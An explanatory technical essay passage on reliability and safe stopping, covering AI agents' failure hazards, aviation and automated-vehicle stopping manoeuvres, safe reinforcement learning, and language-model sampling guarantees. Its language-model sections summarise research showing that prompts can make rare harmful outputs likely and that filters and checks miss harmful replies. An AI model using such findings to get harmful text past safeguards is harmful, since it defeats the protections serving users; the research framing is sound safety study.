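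Replacing a constant hazard with k = 0.6 matters most when high reliability is needed. If an agent succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks, a constant hazard implies 99 per cent success on 52-second tasks. With k = 0.6, tasks must be as short as 3 seconds to reach that rate. The data give little basis for choosing between the curves, since METR's logistic curve was the better fit for as many models as Hamilton's was.

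A k below 1 can result from a mix of easy and hard tasks, so it doesn't show that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. If half the tasks have a constant hazard of 2 per hour and half have a constant hazard of 0.2, the average hazard starts at 1.1 but falls to 0.25 after two hours, because most of the surviving runs are on easy tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that any Weibull curve with k below 1, which describes a falling hazard, could come from tasks that each have a constant or even rising hazard. In one simulation with constant hazards, differences in difficulty between tasks were enough to produce a fitted k of 0.53.

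Repeated runs of the same task can also test whether the hazard is constant during a task. If it is, four successes in four runs are as likely as one success in a single run of a task four times as long. The task length with a 50 per cent chance of four successes should therefore be a quarter of the length with a 50 per cent chance of one. Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's data found that it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4. By Zhao's formula, this corresponds to a k of about 1.6, which means the hazard rises during the task.

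This reading assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this on chains of simple arithmetic, where each answer feeds into the next step. The language model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same task continued to step 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on its first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps than when it had 48. Much of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

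The hazard also rose within individual runs. With a constant hazard, the chance of completing 48 steps would be the square of the chance of completing 24. In the first experiment, the measured chance was about 50 percentage points lower on average. This result may not carry over from artificial arithmetic to software engineering, but it is direct evidence against a constant hazard on at least one kind of task. An agent's half-life on short tasks is therefore weak evidence about how it would perform on much longer ones.

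### Is a tolerated rate an honest form of safety?

Engineers disagree about whether to state such small rates. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, look back on two decades of this dispute. Some experts, whom they respect, reject probabilities for design faults because they think using them wastes resources and invites self-delusion. Others accept that nobody can demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹ for software, and conclude that regulators are right to certify it by checking how carefully the manufacturer developed it.

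The second position describes aviation practice fairly well. For complex systems, the FAA accepts strict development procedures in place of exhaustive testing, which may be impossible. It also considers numerical estimates of crew errors infeasible at present. The rate of 10⁻⁹ therefore covers only what the guidance calls "statistically controllable" hazards, such as the random failure of parts with known records, and is not the probability that the aircraft will crash.

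The most serious objection to such rates is that failures can have a common cause. If a power surge disabled both channels of the flight computer once in 100 million hours, the hazard would rise sixfold, to 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. An engineer who had tested the channels separately would have no reason to suspect this increase.

The telephone switches of the American Bell system show how this can happen after years of good service. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the switches had reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year. On 15 January 1990, a fault in their shared software made them disable one another, disrupting long-distance calls for about nine hours, as much downtime as the requirement allowed in 180 years. The earlier record covered many switches but included no failure that spread from one to another.

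Littlewood and Strigini respond by keeping the probabilities and including doubt about the model in them. Suppose an engineer is 99 per cent sure that a system's failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour, but sees a 1 per cent chance that a mistaken assumption makes it 10⁻⁵. The probability of failure in the next hour is then about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the calculated rate, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. Making the parts ten times as reliable would barely change this. Reducing the doubt to one in 10,000 would lower it to 2 × 10⁻⁹.

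This is more honest than quoting 10⁻⁹ alone, although the 1 per cent is a judgement that no test can confirm. It also gives the rule against single failures a clear purpose, which is to limit the damage when a calculated rate is wrong.

Littlewood and Strigini add that, for software, careful development and proofs are evidence that the program has no dangerous faults at all, rather than evidence of a low failure rate. If an engineer can justify 99.9 per cent confidence that it has none, the probability that the program ever fails dangerously is at most 0.1 per cent, however long it runs. A system with a constant failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour reaches a 0.1 per cent probability of failure after about a million hours.

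## Automated vehicles that stop when in trouble: whether a safe end state exists

An airliner's risk accumulates for as long as it flies, but many machines on the ground can stop. If the stopped state is absorbing, such a machine only has to stay safe until it stops.

Developers of automated cars rely on the idea of a safe end state. When the car can no longer drive safely, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre and stops. How much safety this provides depends on how often the manoeuvre goes wrong, what can happen to the stopped car, and what happens next.

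### The risk of one trip

Suppose a moving car causes harm at a constant rate λ, and trips end in a safe stop at a constant rate ρ, both per hour. A trip is still under way after t hours, with no harm so far, with probability e^(−(λ+ρ)t). Multiplying this by λ and adding up over all t gives

P(harm before the stop) = λ/(λ + ρ).

With λ = 10⁻⁶ and ρ = 2, the average trip lasts half an hour and the probability of harm is about 5 × 10⁻⁷. This probability doesn't grow after the trip, however long the car stays parked.

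If the stopping manoeuvre causes harm with probability f, the total probability of harm becomes (λ + ρf)/(λ + ρ), or roughly λ/ρ + f. For f = 10⁻⁶ this is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, and two thirds of it comes from the stop. Halving the risk on the road would lower the total by only a sixth.

The analysis so far covers a single trip. Even with a perfect manoeuvre, a car that keeps making trips has a 50% chance of causing harm within about 1.4 million trips, and a fleet that makes 100,000 trips a day would cause harm every 20 days on average. If the trips never end and the risk per trip stays the same, eventual harm is certain, as it was for the cart, so a safe stop limits lifetime risk only if the car eventually stops for good.

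### What the rules require

The most widely used definition of a minimal risk condition comes from J3016, a standard by the engineering body SAE International. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) quotes it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) has a similar definition, and describes the minimal risk manoeuvre as aiming to minimise risks in traffic by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition.

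Both definitions of a minimal risk condition require only that the stop reduce the risk. A car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway could qualify if driving on would be riskier. Brettin and colleagues therefore distinguish this condition from a safe state, which has no unreasonable risk.

According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026 and expected them to enter into force in about a month. But under the treaty procedure, member countries have six months to object. The United Nations (2026) notified them of draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July, and it will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object. It therefore cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027.

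A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries such as the United States that do not use the UN's system of vehicle approvals. The *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains that each country then starts its own process to bring such a text into national law.

The UN texts use the weaker term "mitigated risk condition", which does not imply that the risk is as low as possible. They also do not prescribe a particular form of stop. Under a proposal for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which accompanies the regulation, the car should end fully stopped with its parking brake on. It may stop in its lane, on the shoulder, after leaving the motorway or in the nearest parking spot.

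These places carry very different risks, which the reports that manufacturers must file may not show. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) says that a car leaving the conditions it was built for must aim to stop in a safe location. But SAE's *ADS* (2026) says that the regulation does not define an unsafe stop location, and does not require a report when a car stops in one or when conflicts occur during the manoeuvre. Regulators may therefore learn how often cars fail to stop but not how often a completed stop endangers someone, and the trip model needs both figures.

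A draft of the global text also requires that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", which sounds like a guarantee of safety. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US carmakers' association, calls this unachievable because of blocked sensors, unpredictable road users and the physics of braking, and prefers a standard of no unreasonable risk. The objection is reasonable if the rule covers every collision that the car could physically have avoided, since there is no known limit on what other drivers might do. The requirement is weaker if it covers only collisions that are the car's fault. Under the European Commission's 2022 text, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable circumstances.

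### Can a stopped car stay stopped safely?

For a car's own motion, parked is nearly an absorbing state. The brakes hold the wheels until a force exceeds the available friction, so ordinary gusts do not move the car. But the system's state also includes the surrounding traffic, which keeps changing. If traffic never stops coming, a car left in a live lane is certain to be hit eventually.

What matters in practice is how long the car has to stay there. The following figures are invented, but they show how the choice can turn out for a car with a fault on a motorway:

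| Option | Risk of harm per hour | Duration | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the lane until help comes | 10⁻² | 30 minutes | 5 × 10⁻³ |
| Stay on the hard shoulder until help comes | 10⁻⁴ | 30 minutes | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Drive on slowly to the next exit | 10⁻³ | 3 minutes | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

Driving on with a fault is ten times as dangerous per hour as waiting on the shoulder, but it takes a tenth of the time, so the total risk is the same. Stopping in the lane is a hundred times as risky overall as either.

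In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) examine how a car gets out of the minimal risk condition, a step most earlier work omits. They list nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre, including power failure, flash ice and interference by passengers. For five of these, groups of up to eight experts worked through the possible sequences of events as chains of yes-or-no questions.

In most of these cases the car could start the manoeuvre safely and reach a stop. But changing traffic could later make a stop on the shoulder unsafe, and in many chains the stop was an intermediate state, after which the car returned to the road for a while, sometimes with part of its driving system defective. In some cases the car would have carried on breaking traffic rules or operating outside its design limits. The exercise did not measure how often any of this happens, and Kröger and Brettin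 call their comparison of risks only illustrative.

A remote operator usually has to decide what the car does next. Under the EU rules, the car may leave the stop only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. An operator may also request a move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 kilometres per hour. At that speed, reaching a lay-by 200 metres away takes two minutes, which is a long time to be moving along a motorway. The operator may have poor data, several vehicles to look after and little warning. Kröger and Brettin warn that the operator may have to choose between leaving the car where it is and moving it when both are unacceptable.

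They suggest restricting where the car may drive, so that it enters a road only if it could stop there at acceptable risk. This applies the idea of a robust invariant set to the choice of roads. A long tunnel without a shoulder, for example, might be off limits even to a car that could drive through it without difficulty.

### When the manoeuvre is the danger

The simplest manoeuvre is to brake in a straight line. Suppose two cars travel at 50 km/h, one second apart. The car in front brakes at 8 metres per second squared and stops in 12 metres. The driver behind reacts after one second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so needs 30 metres to stop but has only 26, and hits the car in front. If the car in front had braked at 4 metres per second squared, it would have stopped in 24 metres, and the gap would never have fallen below about 8 metres.

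Brettin and colleagues report an earlier simulation of this situation, in which a remotely driven vehicle loses its connection on an urban road with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking and the follower's reaction time, and concluded that straight-line braking could be unsafe under their assumptions. In their view, a stop made without analysing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre.

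Brettin and colleagues also describe how a car can be left without a working fallback even though its automated system and its remote driving system each have one. An automated car reaches a construction site that it can't handle and calls a remote driver. If the connection then fails, the remote driver can't steer, and the automated system is in a place it wasn't designed for. They propose allowing remote driving only where a dedicated on-board system can bring the car to an adequate stop. This doesn't require a reliable connection, which they consider almost impossible to guarantee, but the on-board system then has to provide all the reliability.

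The best-known failure of a stopping manoeuvre happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that it travelled about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7 miles per hour before it stopped again. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

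In its recall report to NHTSA, which covered 950 vehicles, Cruise attributed the second movement to the software misclassifying the crash as a side impact. The software's usual response to some collisions was to move out of traffic. Cruise estimated that without a software change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is between 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about the same size as the λ of 10⁻⁶ in the trip model. This one flaw could therefore double the car's total risk.

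The case also shows why a single average for f can mislead. Pulling over is harmless after most faults but can be very dangerous after a collision, when sensors may be damaged and people may be near or under the wheels. Suppose one stop in 10,000 follows a collision, and pulling over causes further harm in one in 100 of those cases. Those stops alone add 10⁻⁶ to the risk of harm per trip, and thousands of successful stops on ordinary journeys would not reveal this risk.

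The draft global regulation requires the car to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directs it to move. This rule would have prevented the dragging. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that the rule seems to assume such agents are close by, when in parts of the United States they may take much longer to arrive. On an empty road at night, a damaged car in a traffic lane could then wait a long time for permission to move to the shoulder.

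### Many cars stopping at once

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, and the company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage produced so many requests at once that some cars waited too long for an answer and added to the congestion.

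If 20 workers each handle one request a minute, together they can handle 20 a minute. If 100 requests a minute arrive for a quarter of an hour, 1,200 are left waiting, and the last car in the queue stands still for an hour. Each car has followed a cautious rule, but the rule depends on help coming quickly, and that condition fails for all the cars together. The cars share a common cause of failure, like two channels of a flight computer on one power supply.

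Stopped cars may also harm people who are nowhere near them. A single robotaxi stopped at a junction is a nuisance, but dozens can delay ambulances and fire engines during an emergency. A safe set that describes only the car and its immediate surroundings omits this harm.

Regulators have begun to discuss these problems. GlobalAutoRegs summarises two British papers from the 2026 UN talks. The first, from September, lists open questions about how to define the mitigated risk condition, how to assess its risk and what a car must do after it stops. The second, from October, suggests possible new requirements for what a car must do when the remote support it expects does not arrive. In the United States, NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance that may cover remote assistance, emergency responders and behaviour after a crash.

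### Trains, reactors and aircraft

Trains come closer than cars to having a safe end state. When a train's air brakes lose pressure, they engage, so many faults stop the train without any decision by a computer or driver. The signalling system then keeps other trains out of the occupied section of track. A car's brakes can also hold it still, but no comparable system keeps other vehicles away. If a carriage catches fire in a long tunnel, though, even a train may be safer if it keeps moving until it is outside.

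A nuclear reactor can stop its chain reaction within seconds, but its fuel goes on producing heat. This heat is about 6 per cent of full power just after shutdown and about half a per cent a day later. For a reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 megawatts, half a per cent is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away over 20 tonnes of water an hour. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down as intended after the earthquake. The tsunami then disabled the power supplies for cooling, and three cores melted. The shut-down state was safe only while the cooling system worked, so its hazard depended on that system's reliability.

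After a fault, an aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, so the risk depends on how long the diversion takes. Regulators allow some twin-engined airliners to fly routes up to three hours from a suitable airport on one engine. If each engine fails independently once in 100,000 hours, the chance that one of the two fails during a ten-hour flight is 2 × 10⁻⁴, and the chance that the other then fails within three hours is 3 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying these gives a chance of losing both engines of 6 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, just inside the usual limit for a catastrophic failure. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and contaminated fuel could stop both engines.

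### Backup policies for learning systems

Some reinforcement learning methods give the agent a second policy, used only to bring the system back to safety. This backup policy corresponds to the minimal risk manoeuvre. These methods resemble the shields used in grid worlds, but they do not require a list of all safe states in advance.

Bastani (2021) describes one version in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*. Before the learned policy takes each action, a program simulates that action followed by a number of steps of the backup policy. If the simulated run stays in the safe set until it reaches a known invariant set, the system takes the learned policy's action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

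A robot is moving towards a wall at 3 metres per second, can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and has a program that chooses an action every half second. It needs 2.25 metres to stop. If it is 4 metres from the wall, another half second at full speed leaves 2.5 metres, so the program allows it. From 3 metres away, the same action would leave only 1.5 metres, so the robot has to brake immediately. Each permitted action leads to a state from which the robot can still stop in time, so by induction it never hits the wall.

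The induction assumes that an invariant set exists, that the backup policy can reach it from the starting state, and that the simulation covers everything that can happen on the way. The last assumption is easy to meet when the obstacle is a wall, but it fails when a person steps out 2 metres ahead of the robot. The system also need not be at rest in the invariant set. In Bastani's test with a pole balanced on a moving cart, the backup policy has to keep balancing the pole for ever, much as an aircraft has to keep flying.

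With random disturbances, any use of the backup policy may also fail. The risk adds up over repeated uses, as it did with shields that allowed a small risk per action.

Other methods don't need a known safe state and instead learn from data how to return to safety. In *Recovery RL* (2021), Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues first collect examples of failures and train a network to estimate how likely an action is to lead to one. When the estimate for a proposed action is too high, a learned recovery policy acts instead. The researchers compared the method with five earlier ones on six simulated tasks and on a physical robot arm that had to avoid obstacles. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to safety violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation, and 3 times on the real robot.

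That is a substantial improvement for an agent that has to learn by making mistakes, but violations still occurred. The recovery policy moves the agent to states that a network predicts are less risky, but the method includes no proof that any of them is absorbing. A lower violation rate may be enough for a robot arm that bumps into an obstacle. A car with passengers would need separate evidence that the place where it stops is safe, and that someone will come for the car before the place becomes unsafe.

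## Language models that sample their words: what can be guaranteed when every output has positive probability

Once a language model finishes a reply, the text no longer changes, so the risk comes from what it writes before it stops and from how many replies it writes. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, and the standard formula gives every word in the vocabulary a positive probability at every step, so in principle they can produce any text, including harmful text.

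### Why every token has positive probability

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a score zᵢ for every token i, and a program draws the next token with probabilities

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_V)),

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Engineers call this formula softmax. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every pᵢ is positive.

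If the scores are bounded, every token's probability has a positive lower bound. Suppose there are 100,000 tokens and no two scores are ever more than 30 apart. The sum in the denominator is then at most 100,000 times its largest term, and the numerator is at least e⁻³⁰ times that term. Every token therefore has a probability of at least e⁻³⁰/100,000, or about 10⁻¹⁸, whatever the model has written so far.

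Operators often divide the scores by a number called the temperature before applying the formula. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gaps between scores and lowers the bound to about 10⁻³¹. As the temperature approaches zero, the program almost always takes the token with the highest score. The limiting case, called greedy decoding, involves no randomness.

### One string and all harmful strings

Each token has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁸, so a string of 20 tokens has a probability of at least (10⁻¹⁸)²⁰ = 10⁻³⁶⁰, and no finite string is impossible. This alone matters little in practice, because a string with a probability near 10⁻³⁶⁰ would almost certainly not have appeared even if a model had produced a trillion replies a second since the beginning of the universe.

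The total probability of all harmful replies matters far more than the probability of any particular one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens. If 10⁹⁰ of them were harmful and each had a probability of 10⁻⁹⁶, nobody would ever see the same harmful reply twice, yet one reply in a million would be harmful.

*Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (Kao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses this total to define safety. It calls a model safely aligned if the probability of a harmful reply is at most a small number ε for every possible prompt. By the union bound, the probability of at least one harmful reply among n is then at most nε, whoever writes the prompts.

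The number of replies can be very large. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply. It produces one harmful reply a day on average. If the replies are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is 63 per cent, and the chance of a week without any is about 0.1 per cent. (A footnote in their paper equates the daily probability with the expected number, an approximation that works only when both are small.)

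### Why the text always ends

The lower bound on token probabilities also guarantees that the text ends with probability one. One token in the vocabulary marks the end of the text. If its probability is at least 10⁻¹⁸ at every step, the probability that the model is still writing after T steps is at most (1 − 10⁻¹⁸)ᵀ, which tends to zero as T grows. The cart under Gaussian noise eventually hits a wall for the same reason.

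Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, call a model tight if its text ends with probability one. They prove that transformers, the design behind most current language models, are tight if they have a fixed number of layers. They show that the numbers inside such a model stay within a bounded region however long the text becomes. The model's scores for possible next tokens are therefore bounded too, so the end token has a fixed minimum probability above zero at every step.

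Without that minimum, a positive probability of ending at every step would not guarantee that the text ends. Du and colleagues construct a small recurrent network, an older type of model, in which the end token has probability 1/(eᵗ + 1) at step t. This falls so fast that about 30 per cent of texts never end. In a second example the probability is 1/(t + 1), which also tends to zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite, so the text ends with probability one. The Borel–Cantelli argument for fading noise relies on the same distinction between finite and infinite sums.

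The theorem gives no useful limit on length, since the guaranteed minimum probability of the end token would allow an average length of 10¹⁸ tokens. In practice, the end token becomes likely when an answer is complete, and operators also set a maximum length.

Suppose an operator restarts the model after every reply, forever, and never filters its output. Each new reply has at least some fixed positive probability of being any given short harmful string, so the string will eventually appear with probability one. As with the cart, the wait may be too long for the result to matter in practice.

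### How a probability becomes exactly zero

Many systems sample from only the most probable tokens rather than the full softmax distribution. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen level, such as 0.95. Both methods rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one and give every discarded token probability zero.

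Truncation removes tokens that are improbable in context, whether or not they are harmful. For example, suppose that after a dangerous request the first token is "Sorry" with probability 0.97 and "Sure" with probability 0.001. Nucleus sampling at 0.95 keeps only "Sorry", so a reply that begins with "Sure" becomes impossible. Top-k sampling with k = 50 would probably keep both. A slightly different request might raise the probability of "Sure" to 0.1, and then nucleus sampling would keep it too.

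Greedy decoding can keep a text from ever ending. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, a tight model writes "a" with probability 0.7, "b" with 0.2 and the end token with 0.1. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it writes "a" forever.

Rounding can produce unintended zero probabilities. The smallest positive number in a common 16-bit format is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a program that stores probabilities this way rounds 10⁻¹⁸ to zero. The random number generator also limits the possible replies. With a 64-bit seed, a fixed prompt and an otherwise deterministic program, there are at most about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ different replies, a negligible share of the 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens. But no one knows which strings are missing, and they may change with the prompt or the hardware.

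Grammar-constrained decoding deliberately gives some outputs probability zero. Before each draw, a program removes every token that would break a given set of rules. If a model controls a motor and the rules allow only commands of the form "speed" followed by a whole number from 0 to 50, the command "speed 60" has probability exactly zero. The program must also remove tokens that leave no valid way to complete the command, much as a shield keeps a robot in cells from which it can stay safe.

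This guarantee holds with probability one, but it covers only what the rules can detect. They can't detect that a speed of 40 is dangerous when someone is standing in front of the machine. A ban on certain words has the same weakness, since a model can express the same harmful instructions in other words or another language.

### Checking a reply before anyone sees it

The cart's controller had to act before it knew the next disturbance. A chatbot's operator can do better, because a program can sample a complete reply and check it before sending it. If the reply fails the check, the program sends a fixed refusal instead. If the program works and the refusal itself passes the check, every reply users receive passes with probability one, even though the model samples from the full softmax distribution.

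The obstacle to a guarantee is therefore the check rather than the sampling, because for most kinds of harm nobody has a check that is always right. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is harmful and the check misses one harmful reply in 1,000. Then one reply in ten million is harmful and reaches a user, so a service that sends a billion replies a day sends 100 harmful ones.

### Safety as a budget

Some methods build the check into the choice of actions. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) does this for reinforcement learning problems in which each action may add to a safety cost and the total must stay within a budget d with probability one. A budget above zero allows some unsafe moves, so this requirement is weaker than never entering a forbidden state.

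Their method adds the remaining budget z to the system's state. In its simplest form, z starts at d and falls by the safety cost of each action. The policy can then take fewer risks as the budget runs down. Costs are never negative, so once z drops below zero it stays there.

The designer also changes the task's cost, which the policy tries to minimise, to infinity whenever z is below zero. Any policy with a positive probability of overspending then has an infinite expected cost, so an optimal policy with a finite expected cost stays within budget with probability one. This proves the theorem, provided such a policy exists. For the cart under Gaussian noise, with an infinite cost for crossing a wall, every policy has an infinite expected cost over unlimited time, so the theorem does not apply.

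Learning programs cannot work with infinite costs, so Sootla and colleagues use a finite penalty n. They prove that the lowest achievable cost approaches that of the original problem as n grows, but at any fixed n a small risk can still be worth taking. Suppose a safe route costs 1 and a shortcut costs nothing but overspends the budget with probability 0.001. With a single penalty of 200, the shortcut has an expected cost of 0.2 and is the better choice. The safe route would be better only if the penalty exceeded 1,000, or a million if the probability of overspending were one in a million.

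In tests on balancing a double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that went far over budget. Raising it further, to 10,000 or 100,000, increased that number, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems in training. When the state did not include the remaining budget, the policy became overcautious, left part of the budget unspent and did the task worse.

In a simpler pendulum task, policies from five training runs stayed within budget on all 500 test trajectories, 100 per policy. The paper describes these policies as safe with probability one, but 500 trajectories without a violation are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.6 per cent. In a harder navigation task, a few test runs exceeded the budget.

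### InferenceGuard: an almost-sure theorem and a 91 per cent safety rate

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, apply the budget method to language models without retraining them. The state is the prompt, the text so far and the remaining budget, and each action adds a token. A separate learned model assigns the safety costs. Their theorem has the same form as Sootla and colleagues': if an optimal policy has a finite expected cost under an infinite penalty, it stays within budget almost surely. (The paper explains this as a probability "approaching one", but the theorem's conclusion is a probability equal to one.)

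A policy that stays within budget is easy to find if usefulness does not matter, since a fixed harmless refusal will do. Finding a useful one is harder, and their program InferenceGuard searches for it in four steps:

1. It samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens each from the language model.
2. It scores them for usefulness and gives a large penalty to those that are over budget. In one version a second network, the critic, also predicts whether the finished reply will stay within budget.
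3. If no continuation is acceptable, it samples once more and avoids the tokens that it has just tried in the same positions.
4. It keeps the best quarter of the continuations and extends them, up to a total of 128 tokens.

Ji and colleagues tested the program on Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3. The table gives the share of replies within a budget of 10 and the average time per reply. "Best of N" generates N complete replies and picks the best one within budget, if any.

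| Method | Alpaca-7B: within budget | Alpaca-7B: time | Beaver-7B-v3: within budget | Beaver-7B-v3: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 29.47% | 1.1 s | 75.89% | 1.2 s |
| Best of N with budget (N = 500 for Alpaca, 200 for Beaver) | 65.74% | 145 s | 97.76% | 58 s |
| InferenceGuard without critic | 88.14% | 65 s | 99.7% | 39 s |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04% | 71 s | 100% | 39 s |

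These are large improvements, but about 9 per cent of the Alpaca replies still exceeded a budget that the theorem's policy would almost surely stay within. InferenceGuard only approximates the optimal policy that the theorem describes, and it can choose only among the continuations it samples. If 1 per cent of continuations were acceptable and all draws were independent, two rounds of 128 draws would miss every acceptable continuation with probability 8 per cent. If 0.1 per cent were acceptable, that probability would be 77 per cent.

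When both rounds fail, the program continues with what it has. All the continuations then carry the same finite penalty, so the program can return a reply that is over budget. If the penalty were infinite, a policy that did this with any positive probability would have an infinite expected cost, and the theorem would not cover it. Sending a fixed refusal in such cases could raise the measured rate to 100 per cent, but would make the program somewhat less useful.

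The critic can also be wrong. It learned from sampled replies, and the program accepts a continuation if the critic's score for staying within budget is above 0.5, which is far from certainty. The experiments also violate the theory's assumption that costs are never negative, since InferenceGuard's average costs were negative with both language models. A reply could therefore go over budget and later come back under it.

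The 100 per cent for Beaver measures agreement with the learned cost model that both guided the search and scored the results, so a harmful reply that the model scores as harmless counts as safe. The test set has only 3,400 prompts, so even if every prompt produced a reply within budget, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.09 per cent. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, or deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards, to future work.

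### Can a prompt make a rare behaviour likely?

A low average probability of harm offers little protection if someone can find a prompt that raises it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that under certain assumptions such a prompt always exists, however small the original probability.

One analysis treats the model as a mixture of two sources of text, a badly behaved one with weight α and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − α. A prompt changes these weights by Bayes' rule. If the prompt is much more typical of the badly behaved source, the model continues as if that source had probably written it.

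Suppose each suitable sentence multiplies the odds of the bad source by e^β on average. The number of sentences needed to reach even odds is then about

(1/β) · ln(1/α).

With α = 10⁻¹² and β = 5, the length is about six sentences. Reducing α to 10⁻³⁶⁰ raises it only to about 166, because it depends on the logarithm of α. Making a behaviour rarer therefore gives much less protection than one might expect from such small probabilities, and only α = 0 removes the problem.

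The theorem is often useful as a warning, but it requires more than a positive probability of harmful output. If a model writes a harmful sentence with probability one in a million at every step, whatever came before, no prompt can make that behaviour more likely. The theorem excludes such a model by assuming that the two sources remain distinguishable as the text grows and that the bad source behaves badly after every prompt. Softmax sampling guarantees neither condition.

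Nobody can observe the two sources directly, so Wolf and colleagues used substitutes. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to show a negative trait, such as disagreeableness, and used its text to prompt the original safety-trained model. The original's behaviour shifted towards the copy's within a few sentences, roughly as the formula predicts. This supports the mechanism for the traits they tested, but does not show that every rare behaviour has a separate source inside the model. They also found that β was about five times larger in the safety-trained model than in the same model before safety training. From this they conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger.

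Choosing the best of n replies gives little extra protection under the theorem. It adds (ln n)/β sentences to the prompt, or about one sentence for n = 128 and β = 5. But the theorem assumes that the system always returns one of the model's replies, so it does not cover a system that can replace them all with a fixed refusal.

Kao and colleagues later defined safety with a limit ε that holds for every prompt, which Wolf and colleagues' theorem rules out for such mixtures. Kao and colleagues try to reach it by treating a refusal as an absorbing state, so that once the model has begun to refuse, it never goes on to harmful text. Softmax sampling without a forced stop cannot guarantee this, because every other token keeps a positive probability. They therefore aim for states that the model leaves with probability at most δ per step. With δ = 0.01, the value in their example, the probability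 of leaving the refusal within 100 tokens could still be as high as 63 per cent.

Their theorem that repeated training achieves this also has a gap. With the numbers in their example, the formula gives a probability above 1.4 of staying in the refusal and a negative probability of leaving it. They rescale the values in their experiments, but the proof omits that step.

### Measuring rare replies to a single query

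Angell and colleagues measured how often safety-trained models give harmful replies to openly harmful requests, without any jailbreak. They put 313 such queries to five fairly small open models, drew 10,000 replies to each at a temperature of 1, and had another model judge them. The table compares these results with those from a single greedy reply.

| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy reply | Queries with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
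|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of models can depend on how many replies are sampled per query. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 replies per query.

The right-hand column is sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly marked one harmless reply in 10,000 as harmful, a model that never wrote anything harmful would still fail on 63 per cent of the queries. The differences between models suggest that such errors do not explain all the failures, since Olmo-3-7B failed on far fewer queries, but the errors could still account for part of each figure.

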